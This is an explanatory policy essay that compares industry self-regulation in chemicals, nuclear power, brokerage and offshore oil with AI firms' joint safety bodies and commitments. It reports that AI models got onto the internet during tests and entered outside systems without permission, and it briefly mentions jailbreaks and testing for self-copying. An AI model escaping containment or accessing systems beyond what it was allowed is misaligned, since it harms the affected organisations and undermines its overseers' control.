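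They began with another instrumental variable, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of air pollutants the law already required it to control. The code's pollution rules would add little to the costs of a firm with a large share, so it would have more reason to join. Controlling those pollutants usually means burning or absorbing gases before they leave the plant, which should not in itself prevent falls or explosions. Using this method, they estimated that the code prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

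The alternative was matching, which compares each member's plant with non-members' plants similar in size, hazards and other recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, roughly 30 per cent of members' actual accident rate.

Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences between firms, so it may understate the code's benefit if the firms that joined had more hidden dangers than the others. The instrumental variable can correct for these differences, but the size of its estimate is hard to accept because it implies that without the code, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, almost four times the rate elsewhere. The estimate also met only the loosest of the usual standards for statistical significance, and the researchers found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone. The smaller estimate, from matching, is therefore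 safer to use.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer reasons why a code could make plants safer but no cleaner. They argue that an accident costs the firm itself a great deal in wrecked equipment, insurance and legal claims. Preventing one may require little more than attentive managers, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting emissions can mean rebuilding a production process, and because the law left several of the chemicals unregulated, a firm that released less of them might gain nothing.

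Stock-market evidence supports the first part of this argument. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that a typical accident that injured workers lowered the responsible firm's share price by about 1.4 per cent, and a death lowered it by another 2.6 per cent.

Peer pressure is a weaker explanation for the contrast. Chief executives signed reports that covered both safety and pollution, and leading firms pressed the laggards at regional meetings to follow all the codes. If embarrassment in front of colleagues had been enough to change conduct, pollution should have fallen too. Some of the contrast may come from the data, because a firm can misjudge its emissions more easily than the number of people it sent to hospital.

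If self-interest is the right explanation, the code helped firms do something that already benefited them, which is easier than holding them to a promise that goes against their interests. An AI association might likewise find it easier to help members protect their models from theft than to make them delay a release.

### What outside certification added

Debra Phillips, who ran the programme for the association, wrote in 2006 that 87 per cent of its requirements had gone beyond the law in 1988 but only 25 per cent still did in 2002. By then, performance had levelled off in some areas and outsiders were calling for independent checks. Academic criticism also had some effect. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the programme's vice-president, Terry Yosie, replied that the association was taking them seriously and had already replaced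 the old codes.

The association decided that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Some members objected to the expense during an economic downturn, and others feared that paperwork would replace ethics. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether certification made plants safer. The study measured how members' accident record changed after 2005 and subtracted the change among non-members, to remove the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a new law or a recession. Certification had no significant average effect on accidents across 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary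 Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions at 821 plants and also found no discernible average effect.

Certification may still have helped a little. Serious accidents are rare, and the 2014 version of the safety study counted only 150 in almost 22,000 yearly observations of plants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The association had also announced the change three years before it took effect, and firms that prepared early would have improved during the study's "before" period. In the 2014 version, Li and colleagues also found no significant safety benefit from membership as a whole between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the earlier benefit had faded, or that the rest of the industry had caught up. They had to guess which firms belonged between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused repeated requests for its membership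 records.

The scope of the audits may matter more than any of this. A 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, also titled *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explains that auditors certified a firm's management system. They checked that the firm had procedures for setting goals and reviewing its progress, but no rule limited how much pollution it could release, so a heavily polluting firm with good procedures could pass. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* tells readers "Don't just take our word for it" and cites these audits, which confirm that members have implemented the programme's requirements.

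Outside certification has a better record elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut their pollution more than others. Another study found no such link. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 concerns procedures, so the content of the audit cannot fully explain why Responsible Care did worse. One possible reason is that plants chose to seek the ISO certificate, whereas every member of the chemical association had to be audited. Another is that customers cared about the ISO certificate. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to have it.

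Customers also made it possible for a related trade association to be strict. Nash reports that the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, expelled three firms in 1995 for refusing an outside review of their policies. After it introduced on-site audits in 1998, it expelled nine more for refusing them. Members depended on chemical manufacturers that could take their business elsewhere, and preferred one respected audit to a separate inspection by every manufacturer.

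A group of 18 manufacturers went further and paid for inspections of distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. These inspections recorded how a distributor's staff unloaded a truck, whereas an ordinary audit would confirm that written instructions for unloading existed. Nash knew of no study of whether the stricter programme reduced accidents or pollution, but the programme does show that a trade association can expel members when their customers or suppliers want it to.

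### Safety or reputation?

The association had created Responsible Care partly to stop one firm's accident from harming all the others. Barnett and King tested whether it did so, using 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. They predicted each firm's share price from the movement of the whole market, then measured how far the actual price departed from that prediction in the five days after an accident at another firm.

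Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of the code, it cost them about 1.1 per cent. After the code began, the loss was negligible.

Barnett and King found no significant sign that the losses shrank steadily with time, as they might have if memories of Bhopal had simply faded. Before the code, other firms' shares lost about 0.8 percentage points more after an accident at a member of the association than after one at a non-member. Once the code was in place, they lost slightly less after a member's accident than after a non-member's, a change that fading memories would not explain. Non-members' shares benefited as much as members' shares, so non-members were free-riding on a reputation that members were paying to repair.

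Barnett and King think communication explains most of this. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved a centre that gave emergency crews quick advice after an accident. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, though he still did not expect the industry to be safe all the time. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any firm communicated. Investors may instead have believed that members had become safer, and the accident study gives that belief some support.

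The evidence that the code protected the industry's reputation is stronger than the evidence that it changed what members did. The code probably prevented some accidents in its first decade, when doing so also saved members money, but it did not make them cut pollution faster than firms that had not adopted it. King and Lenox suggest why a trade association might settle for protecting its industry's reputation. Fishermen who overfish will run out of fish whatever the public thinks of them, but chemical firms were protecting the public's opinion of them, which they could improve without polluting less.

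This success can also weaken enforcement. Once investors stopped lowering their valuation of the whole industry after each accident, members had less to gain from confronting the worst firms. An AI association that became good at reassuring the public after an incident could likewise lose its members' support for preventing further incidents.

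## Why did nuclear operators and stockbrokers accept bodies that can punish them?

Two American industries have much stronger bodies than the one that ran the chemical code. Nuclear operators let engineers from other companies inspect and grade their plants, and stockbrokers pay for an organisation that can put them out of business. The nuclear operators agreed after an accident threatened their whole industry, and the brokers agreed when the government was ready to regulate them directly.

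### Inspection by fellow operators

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the problem, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the plant's owner nearly went bankrupt. A presidential commission told the industry that obeying government rules was not enough and that it should "set and police its own standards of excellence". Before the end of the year, nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

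*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes self-regulation by INPO as a surprising success, and its title suggests why operators accepted it. Another serious accident might have led the public and the government to close every plant, so each company's future depended on the worst operator. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but nobody expected an accident at one factory to end chemical manufacturing.

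The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its own methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO has 22 members, including every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Members' dues fund its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives hold most of the seats on its board. A council of outsiders advises the board but cannot overrule it.

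An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. The larger visits have usually involved 18 to 25 experts, who examine everything from maintenance to radiation protection and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Many of the visitors work at other plants. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, in addition to engineers who join its staff for 18 to 24 months. Someone who maintains the same equipment elsewhere can recognise poor work, and may also learn a better method to use at their own plant.

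The team compares the plant with standards that often exceed the legal minimum. It gives the plant an overall score from 1 (best) to 5 and explains the result to the utility's chief executive. Between visits, INPO staff monitor data from every plant for signs of decline.

INPO keeps each plant's results from the public but shares them with the other chief executives. Rees describes an annual conference at which INPO's president showed them each utility's name and rating. An executive whose utility had a bad rating had to sit among people whose companies it was putting at risk.

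If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive and then its board of directors. INPO can also call the utility before INPO's own board and, as a last resort, suspend the utility's membership. These steps resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, except that INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant.

INPO's ratings also affect what members pay for insurance. Utilities insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident. NEIL receives INPO's evaluation reports. Members share the cost of each other's accidents, so careful operators have a financial reason to want strict inspections.

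Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm only if their monitoring and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends a specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally one the AI developers own together.

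Only the NRC can make binding rules, fine operators and order a plant to shut down. Its inspectors work full-time at each plant. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that these inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations but could not keep copies. When INPO learns of a violation, it asks the utility to report it to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility does not.

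A regulator may do less when an industry association is strong. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found no evidence that in 1991 the NRC was still relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public wasn't told about faults that might affect nuclear plants.

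INPO officials told GAO that publishing evaluations would make plant staff less candid and utilities more defensive. That is plausible, because inspectors depend partly on what workers tell them. But the secrecy stops outsiders from checking whether INPO's ratings are strict enough.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO faced its hardest test at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

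INPO found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He also met privately with the company's two most senior executives in April 1986. INPO evaluated the plant again that October, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The company's investigators heard allegations that nearly every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

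INPO had identified the plant's weak management more than two years earlier, but its October visit did not reveal the sleeping. Six engineers from General Electric exposed it. The utility had hired them in late 1986 to work alongside the operators on each shift and make them more professional. The engineers first told the utility's managers and, when that had no effect, told the NRC. Operators can behave well during an inspection, but keeping it up for months would be much harder in front of someone who works every shift with them.

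Peer pressure on the executives had also failed. Even after the shutdown, they mainly blamed the plant's staff. In October 1987, after INPO had again given the plant its lowest rating, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he held the company's leaders responsible. He pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but appeared to have held nobody at headquarters to account. He asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials.

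Austin replied that management accepted full responsibility and had already hired 29 people from outside the company. He and the chief executive left in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989.

The case shows that an association can help force out a member's leaders, but INPO did not do it alone. Two years of private criticism had changed little. INPO gained influence once the NRC had closed the plant, and its letter mattered because the people who received it controlled the executives' jobs, the company's insurance and the decision to restart. The NRC had also rejected the company's explanation months before Pate wrote to the board. In the two-firm game, INPO made a breach more likely to be noticed, but others imposed most of the penalty.

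### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American nuclear plants run far more reliably than they did when INPO began. In 1980 they produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year. The median plant's capability factor, a similar measure that leaves out losses beyond the operator's control, is now above 93 per cent. INPO also reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents are close to record lows. But emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and the industry is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

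It is difficult to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could with chemical firms and Responsible Care. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also imposed new requirements, operators gained experience and some of the weaker plants eventually closed.

From the late 1990s, many utilities also sold their reactors to companies that competed in electricity markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram compared these reactors with those that stayed under traditional regulation. In 2012 they reported that deregulation and the consolidation that came with it were associated with a 10 per cent rise in operating performance. The operators of both groups belonged to INPO, so membership cannot explain the difference between them.

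Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant that rarely breaks down puts less strain on its safety systems, but it also earns more money, so its owner would want to improve reliability anyway. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had grown for years despite visits from INPO and the NRC. In 2003, INPO started a programme to look for similar leaks at other plants.

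### How stockbrokers came under FINRA

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, depends much less on peer pressure. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, passed after the Wall Street crash, let stock exchanges continue to govern themselves under a new federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" in the hope of never using it.

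In 1938 Congress extended this arrangement to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. They could form their own association under the SEC, and it could forbid members to give non-members the better prices that dealers gave one another. A dealer who stayed out would therefore lose money on every trade with a member. Brokers had reason to accept the association, both because members got better prices and because the likely alternative was direct government regulation.

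In 1983 Congress required most brokerage firms to join the industry's association, which became FINRA in 2007. Every brokerage firm and broker must now belong to FINRA to trade securities for customers (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. A majority of its directors must come from outside the industry.

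FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers, supervise employees and keep records. It proposes major changes to the SEC, which decides whether to approve them after the public has commented, often within a few months. Minor changes can take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

FINRA's staff examine every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often, to check whether they comply. Computers also search billions of orders and trades for suspicious patterns. If investigators find a violation, the firm can settle or defend itself before a panel that normally includes two people from the industry. FINRA can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

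FINRA's penalties are serious. In 2018 it imposed $61 million in fines and ordered firms and brokers to repay customers $25.5 million. It also expelled 16 of its roughly 3,600 member firms and barred 386 of about 630,000 brokers from the industry. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Brokers who resign to escape these penalties cannot carry on in business, as they might after leaving a voluntary association.

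### The case against FINRA

The worst example of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, happened under FINRA's predecessor. Dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that dealers in many leading shares almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5 cents. On 1,000 shares, the difference would come to $125.

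In 1996, an SEC investigation found that dealers had harassed colleagues who offered narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, and that the National Association of Securities Dealers had not adequately enforced its rules. The dealers had a strong shared norm and punished people who broke it, but they used it to keep prices high. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. According to Thomas, the scandal also led the SEC to require more varied boards, with some seats reserved for the public.

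Critics also consider FINRA too lenient. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), a study of American financial advisers by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct kept their jobs, and 44 per cent of those who lost them found another in the industry within a year. As with doctors, a body that can end a career may not do so. However, some of these records involve offences that would not justify a lifetime ban. Since 2022 FINRA has also been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside for future claims.

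FINRA regulated Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but missed his fraud, one of the largest in history. Madoff had once served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite several detailed warnings, so government regulation alone would not have been a safe alternative. FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers.

FINRA is more open than INPO. It publishes its disciplinary decisions and runs a free website where customers can look up a broker's record. But federal public-records laws do not apply to it, and brokers have been able to get complaints removed from their records. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in 2021 that brokers who had complaints removed were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA made removal harder in 2023.

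Thomas also notes criticism that FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects, and that the people it investigates lack some of the protections they would have against the government. He thinks the law creating any new body could correct these faults. He reports that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with the alternatives and decided that the expertise, flexibility and lower cost of self-regulation outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC would have to do much of FINRA's work itself if FINRA did not exist, so it has a stake in that judgement.

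The constitutional objection is harder to answer. American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final authority. In a case the Cato Institute describes, FINRA tried to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. A federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could put the firm out of business.

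Closer government control would meet this objection but remove some of the reasons for having a private regulator. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review penalties and change rules, and further reviews would slow FINRA down. The Cato Institute therefore recommends that private bodies handle testing and standards, while a government agency makes or promptly reviews any decision to shut a firm out of the market. That division would suit technical work, but the private body could not expel a member independently, as INPO and FINRA can.

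### What the oil industry built instead

On 20 April 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. In August, Claims Journal (2010) reported that the presidential commission on the disaster might recommend an oil industry version of INPO. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation. Pate, who wrote the Peach Bottom letter, was one of two INPO leaders who explained their methods to the commission, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

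The Oil Spill Commission's final report, in January 2011, called for an industry safety institute that would set standards and enforce them. The commission did not think the American Petroleum Institute (API) could do the job. API had written many of the industry's technical standards, and the government had adopted them as regulations. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist and had opposed rules that would have made drilling more expensive. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report, describes the effect on API's safety standards. One industry official told the commission that they increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet.

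API nevertheless created the new body itself, forming the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, as OE Digital's *Sustainable safety crucial to offshore industry* notes. The centre collects safety data from its members, shares lessons from accidents and accredits the auditors who check companies' safety management.

According to Breaking Energy's *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (2015), the centre's first report showed that members had completed 96 per cent of critical maintenance, inspections and tests on schedule, and that all eligible members had undergone an audit of their safety systems. Federal rules already required those audits, which used a standard written by API. The centre published combined figures for its members, whereas INPO grades each plant and shows chief executives how their own plants compare with others. A bad result at the centre also does not automatically reach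 an insurer that all the members own.

Government inspectors provide more of the pressure on individual oil companies. According to *2024 safety compliance Chevron leads the pack* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2025), inspectors recorded 1,464 violations in 10,664 inspections in the Gulf in 2024, or about one for every seven inspections. In 109 cases they ordered a whole facility to stop production. The blog uses these public records to rank companies by name, so anyone can see the kind of comparison that the nuclear industry keeps private.

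The commission had evidence that regulation could make a large difference to safety. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Differences in the work or in reporting might explain some of the gap, but the commission attributed it mainly to different safety cultures and regulatory systems.

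### Why the nuclear design did not travel

| | INPO | FINRA | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Mainly utilities' chief executives | A board with a majority from outside the industry, under the SEC | API, the industry's main lobbyist |
| Rivalry between members | Little at first, more since the 1990s | Intense | Intense, though rivals often share the cost of a well |
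| What members want to hide | Mainly plants' poor ratings | Trading strategies and customers' details | Geological data and drilling methods |
| Ease of inspection | High: fixed plants and familiar equipment | High for trades, lower for hidden fraud | Lower: moving rigs, many contractors and different wells |
| Government regulator | Strong, with inspectors at every plant | Strong, with control over rules and penalties | Weak before 2010, stronger since |

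Nuclear utilities mostly did not compete with one another when they founded INPO. Most had a monopoly in their own area, and state officials set prices that usually let them recover their costs. A utility therefore did not lose customers by telling another how to prevent a pump failure, or by making expensive improvements that INPO required.

Parts of the electricity market have since become competitive, and the operators still share safety information through INPO. This suggests that an established body can survive some rivalry, but it does not suggest that strong rivals would have founded one. Even now, a nuclear plant usually sells nearly all the electricity it can produce, so it loses little when another plant becomes more reliable.

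Oil companies had more to protect from visiting rivals than nuclear operators did, and their shared danger faded sooner. After the blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon well in 2010, the government halted new deepwater drilling for less than five months. The heads of other oil companies told Congress that they would not have drilled the well as BP had, implying that the failings were BP's alone. The presidential commission on the spill disagreed, partly because two of BP's contractors had also made serious mistakes and worked for companies throughout the industry. Yet if companies can persuade the public that one of their competitors is unusually careless, they have less reason to let anyone inspect them.

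FINRA shows that competing firms can accept inspection if their rivals do not carry it out. Its examiners are full-time employees, and every broker must open its records to them. Frontier AI firms are about as few in number as nuclear operators, but they compete as directly as brokers, and an inspector might need to see unreleased models and training methods that would be valuable to rivals. They would accept permanent inspectors with strict duties of secrecy more easily than engineers on loan from a competitor.

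## What have AI firms promised together, and have they kept it?

When Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began planning a standards body in 2026, they already belonged to a trade association and had signed several sets of safety promises. No association sent inspectors to these firms, as INPO does to nuclear plants, so most of the evidence about whether they kept those promises comes from what they chose to publish.

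### Three existing bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year, and the Forum still has six members. According to its *Our mission*, the members fund it through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it. It has the tax status of an American trade association but does not lobby.

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum told a congressional committee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in nearly three years. That figure excludes running costs, but it is small compared with INPO's budget of about $110 million a year. The Forum also writes technical guidance. In late 2026, it invited comments on a draft framework about jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards (Frontier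 Model Forum, 2026).

Its most unusual achievement is an agreement to share warnings, which all its members had signed by March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data
- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon

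The companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year agreeing on this scope. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies too. The update did not give the number of warnings or describe any accident that one had prevented, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agreement has achieved.

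Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a dangerous capability and keeps quiet breaks no rule. Members have a clearer incentive to share when the information protects their income. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect rivals who trained cheap imitations on their models' answers. American officials estimated that such copying cost Silicon Valley billions of dollars a year in profit. Meserole points out that the copying is also dangerous, because a copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Cooperation against copying therefore resembles the chemical industry's success in preventing accidents, which also saved members money.

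The Frontier Model Forum has little power to discipline its members. The Forum's *Membership* sets conditions for joining, including the ability to develop frontier models and a record of commitment to safety. Expulsion would hurt a firm that relied on other members' warnings, but a board of members' representatives would make that decision. The Forum has never announced a penalty against a member, and it has no inspectors to determine whether one is warranted.

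Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of building new institutions. Within four months, three of his organization's six members were planning a separate standards body, which The Information reported would operate without government oversight.

The Partnership on AI has a much broader membership, which now includes more than 100 companies, universities, charities and media organisations. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched it in 2016, and its funding comes from companies and charitable foundations. It publishes guidance on topics such as labelling AI-generated media and releasing powerful models safely, but members need not follow it. The digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. The Partnership includes people who might criticise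 the companies, but it gives them no power over those companies.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance has closer ties to government. Several ministries supported its creation in 2017. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the alliance's safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public", keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A new version in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

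Chinese law already required part of this. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to register many of their models and pass a security assessment before release. A company that skipped the assessment would have to answer to the government, whatever the alliance did. But Zhang and colleagues note that these rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, so the promise about frontier misuse goes further and is also harder to check. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to hack and to copy themselves but has not disclosed the results.

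### What the companies agreed to do

Western companies have made four main joint promises, all at the invitation of a government or, in the latest case, a king.

| Promise | Who joined | Deadlines | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | None | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Nobody officially, but the public can see whether a framework exists |
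| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | None at first; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that each company hires |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Companies that helped to draft them | None | Nobody |

The White House commitments of 2023 had eight parts. Companies agreed to share information about risks and to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to find dangerous flaws. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would also reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, and publish what their models could and could not do safely. Finally, they agreed to research AI's risks to society and to use AI against problems such as climate change and cancer.

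The White House presented these commitments as a way to make products safe before release, but the testing commitment did not name any result that would require a company to hold back a model. The first seven companies' promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available, while those of the companies that joined in September 2023 applied only to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

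In the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged, each company agreed to decide in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not do so, it would not develop or release the model. This is the most demanding of the four promises, since keeping it could mean giving up a product while rivals continued to sell theirs. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

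The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI earlier that year. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers". In plain words, each company agreed to:

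1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not break into computer systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing.
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the process.

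The promise about break-ins came after several had occurred. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet during tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. This part of the accord filled a gap, since neither earlier promise specifically required companies to contain a model during testing.

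In other respects the accord requires less of companies than the Seoul commitments do. It sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The accord also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so some of these gaps may close. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign the accord. Nvidia and xAI signed it but are not members.

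King Charles III had invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland earlier that September. The resulting principles cover a wider range of subjects. They include a statement that "technical power confers no right to govern" and a rule that people must make any decision to kill, convict or imprison someone. They also call for international agreement on limits to dangerous uses, such as biological weapons and AI that copies itself.

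It is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the companies signatories, but Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that they agreed to the principles and that none formally signed. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the drafting, did not intend to create a regulatory system. It hopes the principles will help people ask the right questions, which is a reasonable aim but gives nobody grounds to accuse a company of breaking them.

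### How the 2023 commitments scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check on any of these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned each of 30 short passages from the eight commitments into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. They then looked for answers in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the passage described.

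The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 per cent). Apple had joined only in July 2024, which gave it five months to publish anything. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed better than what they did. A company may protect its weights well and have a good reason not to describe how. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so companies that said nothing about the others did not break a promise. Some companies also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. Conversely, a company could score a point for a practice that worked badly, or for one it had adopted before it made the promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge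 most of these limits and blame the design of the commitments, which included no way to check what companies did.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, each with at least 60 per cent. The Forum might have made its members more careful, but it also selects companies that have already shown a commitment to safety, whereas in the chemical industry dirtier firms were more likely to join the association. The Forum's members are also large companies with plenty of staff to write safety documents, and all six were among the first to sign. The study cannot separate these explanations.

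### Promises that companies broke

Seoul's requirement to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a framework exists. According to a November 2025 paper, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one nine months after the deadline. The following month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, which leaves the same eight: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

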